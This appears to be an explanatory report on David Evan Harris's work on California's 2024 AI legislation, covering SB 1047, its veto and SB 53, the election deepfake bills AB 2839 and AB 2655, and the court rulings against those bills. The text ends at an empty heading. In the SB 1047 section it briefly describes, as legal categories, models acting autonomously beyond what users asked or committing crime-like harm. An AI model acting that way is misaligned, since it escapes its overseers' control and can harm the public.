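# David Evan Harris's advocacy for California AI safety legislation in 2024

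## David Evan Harris and California's AI bills of 2024

David Evan Harris teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and advises public bodies and civic groups on technology policy. In 2024 he argued that lawmakers should impose binding rules on AI companies. He also helped write two California bills against election deepfakes, which are realistic fake or altered audio, images or video that could deceive voters about a candidate, an official or the voting process. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 17 September. Twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious and far more disputed bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm.

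Harris drew attention largely because of where he had worked. From 2018 to 2023 he was on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta during those years. He told a US Senate subcommittee that he had helped lead efforts against online election interference, worked to protect public figures, and driven research on ethical AI and its governance, and that neither team still existed (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). According to *David Evan Harris*, a profile from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, he managed teams of researchers who studied election integrity, misinformation, hate speech, political violence, the harassment of activists and journalists, and fairness in AI systems.

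Harris trained as a sociologist, taking a master's degree at the University of São Paulo, and he uses the social science methods of interviews, surveys, ethnography and scenario planning. Before joining Facebook, he spent ten years at the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, where he was research director. His expertise is therefore more in how people use and abuse technology than in how AI models are engineered, and the bills he worked on fall well within that expertise.

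Harris is a chancellor's public scholar at Berkeley and a continuing lecturer at its Haas School of Business. He teaches courses on AI ethics, civic technology, and social movements and social media. Tech Policy Press' *David Evan Harris* also mentions fellowships at several research institutes and a place on the news site Insider's "AI 100" list.

Harris was connected to the California legislature through the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), where he is a senior policy adviser. CITED is a project of California Common Cause, which campaigns on elections and government reform. In *Our Agenda*, CITED described its work as advising policymakers in Sacramento, educating voters and supplying analysis to the press. It also announced that it was sponsoring a package of bills in the 2024 session against digital threats to elections.

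### How a California bill becomes law

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes or backs it, and often supplies the first draft and the expert witnesses. The legislator who introduces the bill and carries it through is called its author. People outside the legislature, such as Harris, can therefore help write laws.

A bill's author introduces it in either the 40-member Senate or the 80-member Assembly. After about a month, committees that specialise in its subject may hear, amend and vote on it. The author can sit on such a committee or even chair it. Gail Pellerin, for example, chaired the Assembly Committee on Elections (2024), the first committee to hear her deepfake bill, AB 2839. Bills that would cost the state money then go to an appropriations committee, which puts the expensive ones on a "suspense file" and decides most of them in a single hearing.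 Many bills fail at this stage without a public debate.

A bill that survives goes to a vote of the full chamber and then through the same process in the other chamber. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, and the legislature can override a veto only with the votes of two-thirds of the members of each chamber. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 AI bills headed to Governor Newsom at the end of the session, and he had until 30 September 2024 to act on them.

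### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Its subject was frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which companies usually train at very high cost. Since nobody can measure "most capable" directly, the drafters used computing power and money as stand-ins. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was a "covered model" if it met both of two conditions:

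- its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations (a hundred trillion trillion);
- that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

A company could also become responsible for a covered model by fine-tuning one, or training it further on new data, if this took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that spent less adapting somebody else's model did not count as a developer. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to reset the computing thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

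"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It did not list election deepfakes, which were Harris's own field.

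Most of the duties took effect before training began. A developer first had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out its safeguards, its tests for critical harm, the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and the procedure for changing the protocol. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Senior staff were responsible for compliance. The public would see a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could ask for the full one.

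Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

The shutdown duty covered only a model's training and the copies its developer controlled. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, therefore did not need a way to switch off copies on other people's machines. (Harris calls such models "unsecured".) The duty of care went further, requiring developers to take reasonable care that unmodified copies held by others did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Meta had an obvious interest in how regulators would read that duty, because people had downloaded its Llama models more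 than 300 million times by the summer of 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

In addition to the company's own checks, the bill required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general. The developer also had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had occurred. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's parameters, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, provided the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

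Under the bill, a developer could not stop workers from going to the attorney general or the state labour commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules. The same protection applied if they believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover and the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks were also protected. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send the person who complained a monthly update.

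Companies that rent out very large computing clusters, capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, also had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and had to be able to cut them off. At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in under twelve days.

The attorney general was responsible for enforcement and could sue for damages and ask a court to order a company to stop. The heaviest civil penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model just over the cost threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could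 compare the developer's protocol with those of companies that made similarly powerful models.

The bill also included a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing service for researchers and start-ups. The plan depended on the legislature funding it later.

### The August amendments

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times, according to the version list in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The last two rounds, on 19 and 22 August, came after the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted to pass the bill only with changes. The final text lacks two provisions that The Markup had described in the days just before that vote.

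One was the Frontier Models Division, a new government office that would have reviewed developers' safety certifications, accredited auditors and issued guidance. A regulator of this kind had been part of the plan since the spring, when the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, mentioned "a state entity to oversee the development of these models". The final version instead assigned the regulations to the existing Government Operations Agency, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including one member each from the open-source community and the AI industry and one expert in AI safety.

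The amendments also removed criminal liability for perjury. Under the earlier version, a developer who lied to the state about a model's design or testing committed a crime. The final version kept the signed statement of compliance but left enforcement to the civil courts.

### Supporters and opponents

A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, names three sponsors of SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and the youth group Encode Justice. CITED is not among them, and Harris's opening statement to the US Senate mentioned the two deepfake bills but not SB 1047.

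The bill's best-known supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and publicly accused it of breaking its own safety procedures, also supported it. Google and Meta, Harris's former employer, opposed the bill, as did the start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 start-up founders. Two prominent academics, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Ion Stoica of Berkeley, Harris's university, also opposed it. The AI company Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers made certain amendments, including abolishing the Frontier Models Division.

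### The three bills in the legislature

The deepfake bills moved through the same session on almost the same schedule. AB 2655 required large online platforms to block or label deceptive content about California elections, according to Plural Policy's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024). Plural Policy's *Elections* (2024) summarises AB 2839 as barring people and committees from knowingly and maliciously distributing election advertisements containing such content.

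| Step (2024) | SB 1047 | AB 2655 | AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 7 February | 14 February | 15 February |
| First chamber | Senate 32–1, 21 May | Assembly 56–1, 22 May | Assembly 59–4, 22 May |
| Second chamber | Assembly 48–16, 28 August | Senate 31–9, 27 August | Senate 32–5, 29 August |
| Concurrence | Senate 30–9, 29 August | Assembly 59–8, 28 August | Assembly 63–8, 30 August |
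| Reached the governor | 9 September | 9 September | 11 September |
| Outcome | Vetoed 29 September | Signed 17 September | Signed 17 September, in force at once |

The official Assembly vote on SB 1047 was 48 to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). In the Senate, opposition to the bill grew from one vote in May to nine in August, but the deepfake bills also gained opponents over the summer, so this growth alone is weak evidence of a turn against SB 1047 in particular. The Assembly vote is stronger evidence, because both deepfake bills finished there with more than the 54 votes that make up two-thirds of the chamber, while SB 1047 fell six votes short of that number, which is needed to override a veto. FastDemocracy's copy of the bill's history ends on 29 September, with the veto back in the Senate and awaiting consideration.

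## SB 1047 and the objections of its opponents

Harris did not mention SB 1047 in his opening statement to the Senate on 17 September 2024, although the bill was then awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. According to Hendrix's transcript, nobody asked Harris about it afterwards, and he did not raise it himself.

The bill's supporters did recruit people with backgrounds like his. Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement in its favour that month, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Harris, a former Meta employee, could have signed, but Axios named only three signers: Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's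 sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, offered journalists a list of experts to interview. The list included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whose conferences Harris had attended, and William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, who had testified beside Harris, but it did not include Harris. Neither the statement nor the list shows whether he supported or opposed the bill.

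Harris set out his views on AI law in general at the hearing and in an article a year later. They address many of the same issues as the main objections to SB 1047, although he did not offer them as a defence of that bill.

### Open-weight models

Many opponents said SB 1047 would damage open AI development. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, complained of "undue burdens" that would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and leave them more reliant on proprietary ones. A letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, dated 19 August 2024 and published by the House Science Committee Democrats, predicted that developers would keep their most capable models closed or that open development would move to another jurisdiction. The letter also described openness as critical to the safety and transparency of AI systems.

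The bill placed few direct duties on start-ups, so this argument is about companies such as Meta and their duty of care over copies of their models that other people had downloaded. A company could avoid that duty by not releasing a model, and start-ups would then lose free access to it. How likely this was depends on how hard the duty would have been to meet, which nobody could know until a court applied it.

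Speaking about AI law in general, Harris said "there should be no exemptions to any AI laws" for open models. He told the senators that companies had pushed very hard for such an exemption from the European Union's AI Act, and that Congress should expect the same request. He opposed an exemption because a developer can withdraw a service, but once model weights are released, "you never get them back".

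He illustrated this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. The Stanford Internet Observatory had reported in December 2023 that data used to train AI models contained thousands of known images of child sexual abuse, and Harris said that this model was trained on them. He contacted the companies involved while preparing an article on the subject for the technology magazine IEEE Spectrum. One of them, Runway ML, then removed the model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, though Harris acknowledged that his enquiry might not have been the cause. But other versions stayed on Hugging Face, people uploaded dozens more, and another site, Civitai, continued to host models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

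The case of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is good evidence that a model's release cannot be undone, which is a good reason to test models before release, as SB 1047 would have required. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 was far too small and cheap for the bill to cover, and the bill's definition of critical harm did not include the abuse Harris described. Harris also did not address what start-ups and researchers would lose if companies stopped publishing weights.

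Margaret Mitchell, a Hugging Face researcher who testified at the same hearing in a personal capacity, proposed an option between open and closed models. Under her "gradient of openness", a developer could require people to identify themselves or complete training before downloading a riskier model. This keeps more of the benefits of openness than a closed model does, but it does not solve the problem Harris raised, because anyone who gets access can pass the weights on.

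### Innovation

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI predicted that SB 1047 would hamper innovation because it regulated how companies develop models instead of the harms that people cause by using them. A law on use would punish someone who attacked a power grid with the help of AI, while SB 1047 put duties on the model's maker before anyone had done any harm.

Smaller firms made similar complaints. Many start-up founders signed the *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto, as did engineers at Meta and Nvidia and a doctoral student at Berkeley. The *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* from the R Street Institute, a think tank, called for major amendments or the bill's withdrawal. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was the most prominent academic critic. Yoshua Bengio (2024) answered her in Fortune, calling the bill a "light touch and measured first step". The AI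 company employees who backed the bill disagreed with their employers about what was practical, writing that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

At the Senate hearing, Harris, again speaking about AI law in general, argued that companies gain from "clear rules of the road". Without them, he said, AI companies would still end up in court, where judges would apply decades-old statutes and general injury law to products nobody foresaw when those laws were made. He added that the chief executives of almost all the major AI companies had called for regulation.

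He returned to the subject in October 2025 in *California Is Getting its 'AI Act' Together* (Liebert and Harris, 2025), written with Drew Liebert, the director of CITED. They compared AI rules to seat belts, air bags and speed limits, which make driving safer without stopping people from getting where they need to go. They argued that innovation depends on consumer trust, which transparency and accountability create.

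The car comparison shows that an industry can prosper under safety rules, but Liebert and Harris go on to make a stronger claim, that clear and fair rules can "spur innovation". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who testified alongside Harris, gave a better example of this. She said that when US rules made banks pay for credit card fraud, the banks invested heavily in card security. Her example also explains how a rule can lead to innovation, because this one moved the cost of a harm to the companies best placed to prevent it, and they found new ways to do so.

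Neither side produced a serious estimate of what SB 1047 would cost. ITIF's *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024), a statement from a technology policy think tank, referred to a "potentially devastating blow" to California's technology sector. That is hard to reconcile with a bill limited to models that cost more than $100 million to train, since an annual audit and a written safety protocol would have been minor expenses at that scale. Delayed releases and the fear of lawsuits were more plausible burdens, but they are much harder to measure.

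Harris's argument also fits SB 1047 less well than it first appears to, because the bill's central rule was not especially clear. Developers had to take "reasonable care", and a company might learn only in court whether its precautions had been enough. Mitchell's view also helps the bill's critics. She thought regulation could encourage innovation by setting goals that companies must show they have met, but warned of "serious issues" when lawmakers get into the details of how developers build the technology. SB 1047 did some of both, letting each company design its own safety protocol but requiring the company to have one in place before training began.

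### State or federal law

Business groups also argued that California was the wrong place to regulate frontier AI. In May 2024, an industry coalition told a state Senate committee that the issue was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level", in a letter published by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). The coalition that wrote through the R Street Institute feared that California would become an "unfortunate outlier".

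Harris agreed with some of the opponents' objections. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked him whether protections like California's would work nationally and what he would add to them. Harris answered that Congress could pass laws that California could not. He said that licensing AI companies, registering their systems and holding them liable for harm would be very costly for a state to enforce, particularly for California, which had a budget deficit, much smaller agencies than the federal government and most of the industry to supervise. He also thought the politics might be harder in California.

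A year later Harris sounded more impatient. He and Liebert wrote that ideally Congress would set a strong national framework, but that Californians "cannot wait for a federal standard that may never come". He still preferred federal law, as he had when he spoke to the Senate, but by 2025 he was arguing that a state should do what it could in the meantime.

His point about cost counts less against SB 1047 than it might seem. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) stressed in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill had no licensing regime and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission before training a model. After the August amendments also removed the new regulator, the state would have had to pay only for enforcement and some regulations, a much smaller undertaking than the one Harris thought California could not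 afford.

Harris listed "states with many different laws", which he called more costly in itself, among the burdens that companies would face without clear regulation. He meant this as a reason for Congress to act, but opponents of SB 1047 could have quoted it as a reason for California not to. The concern was realistic. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that New York was working on its own AI safety law by the time California passed a law narrower than SB 1047 in 2025.

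The argument for leaving the matter to Congress works only if Congress acts. Seventeen months after the industry coalition said the federal government was dealing with the issue, Liebert and Harris described Washington as "gridlocked on technology policy" and objected to federal attempts to override state laws. Differing state rules do burden companies, but in October 2025 the practical alternative was no binding rules on these risks at all.

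### Catastrophic risks and present harms

SB 1047 dealt with disasters that had not happened, and some critics doubted that there was enough evidence to legislate against them. ITIF vice president Daniel Castro said in the group's statement that the bill's safety measures "lacked an evidence-based foundation". In the sponsors' press release, Senator Wiener called any such suggestion "patently absurd" and pointed out that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill.

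Harris told the senators that his own work concerned bias, election deepfakes and, more recently, harm to children. Russell had invited him to conferences with hundreds of computer scientists who had devoted their careers to stopping AI from wiping out humanity. Harris said that, as a sociologist, he had found it "a little bit difficult" to decide what he thought, but he found almost no disagreement on policy. He and the computer scientists wanted liability, licensing and registration. Many of them also worried about deepfakes and so favoured provenance data, which shows whether AI made a piece of content. He therefore told Blumenthal that it might not matter much when AI would become as capable as people.

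This is a sensible way to build a coalition, and it works for laws that address both kinds of harm. If preventing discrimination and fraud is enough to justify a licensing rule, legislators can pass it without settling how likely extinction is. But this approach is not evidence that the catastrophic risks are real, so it cannot justify a law whose main benefit would be preventing catastrophes.

SB 1047 mainly addressed catastrophic risks. It had no licensing or provenance rules, and it did not cover election deepfakes or biased decisions about loans and jobs. It would have created liability only for a narrow set of developers. Someone who shared Harris's priorities but doubted the catastrophic risks could have agreed with everything he told the Senate and still seen little reason to support the bill. Being in Russell's company had helped persuade Harris that the two camps wanted the same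 policies. Russell supported the bill and signed the letter with Bengio and Hinton.

Saunders gave direct evidence about the risks at the same hearing. He said that OpenAI's newest system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that it was the first system to show steps towards that danger. He put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10 per cent or more. That probability was a personal estimate, but the finding about biological threats concerned an existing system. The finding is therefore a more direct answer to the charge of speculation than Harris's observation that people with different fears wanted similar laws.

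### The veto

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 overlapped with the industry's, but he did not say that California should leave AI to Congress or that the risks were imaginary. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors must face severe consequences.

Newsom wrote that the bill, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so; GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* quotes the passage. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes his complaint that it applied strict standards to "even the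 most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted any law to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

Wiener replied that Newsom was criticizing the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office could have raised these points while there was still time to amend it. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's call for safety protocols. He argued that the bill's main effect would have been to make companies that spent $100 million on a model write, publish and follow such a protocol.

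Newsom's two complaints about scope are consistent if he wanted a law based on how people use AI, regardless of the model's size. Harris's example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a small model that caused serious harm, supports disregarding size, but his argument about released weights counts against basing the law on use. Someone who wants to build a weapon will not do it in a hospital or a bank, where a regulator can inspect the system, and no regulator can withdraw a model once its weights are public. For such misuse, the developer's decision to release the weights is the last point at which the law can have much effect.

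The veto message also shows how differently Newsom regarded the bills Harris had worked on. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) praised the legislature for proposals that responded to "current, rapidly evolving risks", such as threats to the democratic process, misinformation and deepfakes, but he credited SB 1047 with drawing attention to threats that "could emerge".

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he was working with Fei-Fei Li and other researchers on "responsible guardrails" for generative AI and promised to take the matter up with the legislature in its next session, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), and Google thanked him.

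### The 2025 report and SB 53

In its final report, published in June 2025, the governor's working group called for "targeted interventions" that would balance AI's benefits against its harms, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, before the legislature, and his office revised it to follow the report more closely. The legislature passed it in September, and Newsom signed it later that month.

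SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework on their websites explaining their approach to safety, including the standards and best practices they use. It also protects whistleblowers, a part of SB 1047 that had attracted little opposition. The Markup noted in 2024 that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about those protections even in long letters to lawmakers. One supporter, quoted in a press release on the California State Senate website, said the new law builds on AI companies' voluntary commitments.

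In their article, Liebert and Harris called SB 53 a "landmark law" and "an initial but important effort to prevent catastrophic misuse" and protect whistleblowers. They did not mention SB 1047, so the article does not show whether they would have preferred that stronger bill.

Winshell was more critical, reporting that legislators had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry and had traded away provisions on safety and liability. This is hard to reconcile with Harris's favourable verdict, because a year earlier he had told the Senate that liability was one of two essential parts of any AI law. The word "initial" suggests that Harris and Liebert knew the law was incomplete. They wrote that California's progress in 2025 had been incremental "in the face of furious opposition" from parts of the industry, and that none of the new laws was nearly as broad as the EU's AI Act.

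For 2026, they wanted the legislature to ban the sale and misuse of precise location data, to make companies assess and disclose how automated systems affect decisions on housing, jobs and credit, and to impose real financial consequences on platforms that harm children. They did not ask for stronger duties on frontier developers. Harris's work in Sacramento seems to have had a similar focus. CalMatters' *David Harris*, a record of testimony that is very probably his, lists four appearances at hearings in 2025: three on the AI Transparency Act, which CITED sponsored, and one on deceptive media in election advertisements.

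The legislature took up some of these subjects the following year. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, reported in mid-September that Newsom had already signed bills on chatbots and independent audits. Legislators had also passed SB 947, which would forbid employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Liebert and Harris had called for worker protection in general terms but had not proposed that rule in their article.

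## The election deepfake bills Harris helped write

Harris told the Senate that he had helped craft two bills on election deepfakes. AB 2839 restricted the people who spread the deepfakes, and AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label them.

Both deepfake bills came from a package of four bills that CITED sponsored in 2024. Common Cause's *Bills to Address AI's Threats to Elections Clear First Hurdles* lists the other two as AB 3211, on provenance data, and SB 1228, which would have required social media companies to label influential users who did not provide basic identity information. Newsom signed only the deepfake bills.

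California already had a narrower law on election deepfakes. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2655 (Berman)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, a 2019 law barred people from distributing deceptive audio or video of a candidate in the 60 days before an election if they meant to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. The law allowed material labeled as manipulated, and only the candidate could sue.

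### AB 2839

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) applied to any "person, committee, or other entity" that knowingly distributed "materially deceptive content" with malice. This meant audio, images or video that someone had intentionally created or altered digitally and that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. Malice meant knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. The law covered any public message about a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or the vote count, not just paid advertising.

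The ban covered false portrayals of four kinds:

- a candidate, if the content was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects;
- an elections official, if it was reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in a result;
- an elected official, if it was reasonably likely to do either;
- voting machines, ballots or polling places, if it was reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in a result.

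It began 120 days before an election. For elections officials and voting equipment, it continued until 60 days afterwards.

Satire that could fool a reasonable person had to be labelled as "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". On a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout and be at least as large as any other text. News organisations could show a deepfake if they made clear it was not real, and online platforms were not liable.

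Anyone who saw or heard the deepfake could sue, as could elections officials and candidates and committees in the election. They could seek damages or a court order to stop its distribution, and courts had to give requests for such orders priority over other cases. Plaintiffs needed "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

### AB 2655

AB 2655 applied to platforms with more than a million users in California. The June 2024 version required them to look for deepfakes with the best tools available and store copies of blocked or labelled content for five years. It also made them responsible for fakes they "should know" about, and might have required them to scan private messages. After the committee's staff raised legal problems, the bill's author, Marc Berman, agreed to remove the storage rule, exclude private messages and make platforms responsible only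 if they knew about a fake or acted recklessly.

The final law required platforms to remove a deepfake once it was reported. Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024 (AB 2655)* gives a 72-hour deadline for content posted in the 120 days before an election. For content about elections officials, the period again ran until 60 days after the election. Platforms had to label some other deceptive election content, including deepfakes posted too early for the removal rule.

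The law exempted satire, even if it was unlabeled, and it exempted news publishers and broadcasters that met certain conditions. Candidates, elected officials, elections officials and government lawyers could ask a court to make a platform comply, according to the official summary on CalMatters. Ordinary voters could report a deepfake but could not sue.

### A fake recording a week before the vote

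Suppose that a week before a mayoral election, someone posts a fake recording on X of a candidate accepting a bribe. Under AB 2839, the candidate, or anyone who had heard the recording, could sue the person who posted it and ask for an urgent order to take it down. The plaintiff would have to prove that the recording was fake and that the poster knew this or was reckless about it. If the poster was anonymous or abroad, a lawsuit might achieve little before election day.

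AB 2655 addressed that problem by placing the obligation on the platform. If the candidate reported the recording on the day it appeared, X would have to remove it by about four days before the vote. If X refused, the candidate could ask a court to order its removal. If the recording had appeared five months before the election, X would have had to label it instead.

If the poster had meant the recording as a joke, X could have left it up without a label, but AB 2839 would still have required the poster to add a spoken label at the beginning and end of the recording.

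### CITED's case for the bills

CITED made most of the public case for the bills through Jonathan Mehta Stein, its board chair, and Drew Liebert, its director. Its press releases on the package do not quote Harris, but he probably agreed with their arguments, since he advised CITED and had helped write the bills.

CITED's main example was a robocall in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice and urged Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Common Cause's *Three Bills Addressing Dangers of AI to Elections Pass Assembly Floor* says such a call would break California law if the bills passed. AB 2839 would have prohibited it, but AB 2655 did not cover telephone calls. In a letter that the Senate committee quoted, CITED also cited deceptive uses of AI in elections in Slovakia, Bangladesh, Argentina and Pakistan as showing the technology's power "to skew election results". These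 examples show that people were using deepfakes to deceive voters, but CITED offered no evidence that a deepfake had changed a result.

In a press release from the Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman (2024), Stein argued that platforms profit from hosting political debate and should take "modest steps" to protect it. CITED added that the platforms already had the tools they needed and faced similar requirements in the European Union. Common Cause's *Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Laws to Address Unregulated AI's Threat to Democracy* cites a November 2023 poll in which 84 per cent of California voters said they were concerned about digital threats to elections.

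### The objections and CITED's replies

A coalition of industry groups, including the internet trade association NetChoice, objected that platforms often cannot tell whether content is fake, calling detection "an evolving and imperfect science". Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, added that no platform could know what every candidate in every local election had said. Common Cause's CITED defended the laws in a set of First Amendment notes. It wrote that platforms had to remove content only "upon notification", and only if it would deceive a reasonable person, a standard that courts use routinely.

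That reply answers only half of the objection. A report helps a platform find a recording but not determine whether it is genuine, and the fakes that would deceive a reasonable person are the hardest to identify. A candidate recorded taking a bribe could also report the genuine recording as a deepfake.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, expected platforms to remove too much. In *FIRE statement on California's Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act*, its director of public advocacy, Aaron Terr, predicted that companies flooded with complaints would "err on the side of caution", as they do with copyright complaints. Common Cause stressed in its notes that AB 2655 allowed only court orders, with no civil or criminal liability. This reduced the pressure on platforms, but the law still let people sue a platform for leaving up a fake and not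 for taking down a genuine recording.

Terr also wrote that AB 2839 "criminalizes" sharing deepfakes of candidates for any reason, "even to criticize" them. He was wrong about the criminal penalties, as CITED's notes make clear. But he was closer to the truth about the reasons for sharing than CITED, whose notes say that the law banned only deepfakes "intended to deceive" and that only "bad actors" needed to worry. AB 2839 did not require intent to deceive. Someone who reposted a deepfake to expose it would know it was false, and so would meet the law's definition of malice. A court might have decided that a clear warning in the post stopped the content from being deceptive, but only news organisations had an explicit exemption for this. The 2019 law had required intent to injure or deceive, so AB 2839 was broader in this respect too.

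Industry groups and FIRE also argued that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. CITED told legislators that the bill avoided this conflict. The committee's staff were less confident, noting that some courts, including California's Supreme Court, had applied Section 230 even when a plaintiff wanted only a court order. The staff expected a legal challenge.

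### The court rulings

Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, sued minutes after Newsom signed the bills. In July 2024 he had posted a parody of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign that used an AI imitation of her voice, and Newsom had publicly condemned it. *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, says he had labelled the video as parody, but that the label AB 2839 required was too large to fit on his videos.

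On 2 October, 15 days after AB 2839 took effect, federal judge John Mendez blocked all of it except a part about audio. Mendez accepted that deepfakes posed significant risks, but wrote that most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel", according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. He objected that it required no actual harm and covered anything likely to affect a candidate's "electoral prospects". He noted that people could already sue for defamation, and that a labelling rule might be constitutional if it was narrow enough. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502 (Pellerin)* (2025) quotes this part of his decision at length.

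Mendez permanently struck down AB 2839 on 29 August 2025. He applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a restriction on speech is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reports that he found California had chosen censorship over fact-checking and counter-speech, and had let too many people sue. He also found that compulsory labels would "kill the joke" and that the law was too vague, partly because the state could not say whether Kohls's video broke it.

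AB 2655 failed for a different reason. X Corp., which owns X, and the video platform Rumble had also sued, and the state agreed not to enforce the law while the case continued. On 20 August 2025, Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode AB 2655 and permanently barred the state from enforcing it against the two companies. He did not decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment. The order protects only X Corp. and Rumble, but its reasoning applies to any online service.

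California appealed in September 2025. The plaintiffs filed a brief in March 2026 defending the decision on AB 2655, and their lawyers' account lists no appeals court ruling. AB 2655 remains on the books, but the state cannot enforce it against X or Rumble and would have difficulty enforcing it against anyone else.

CITED had called both laws "narrowly tailored". Mendez rejected that claim for AB 2839, and the law's text supports him. CITED wrote in its notes that the ban applied only when the risk was highest, but the ban covered the 120 days before "any election in California", which would come to about eight months in a year with a June primary and a November general election. The ruling on AB 2655 did not test the claim, because Section 230 can override even a very narrow law that makes platforms answerable for their users' posts.

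### The 2026 rewrite

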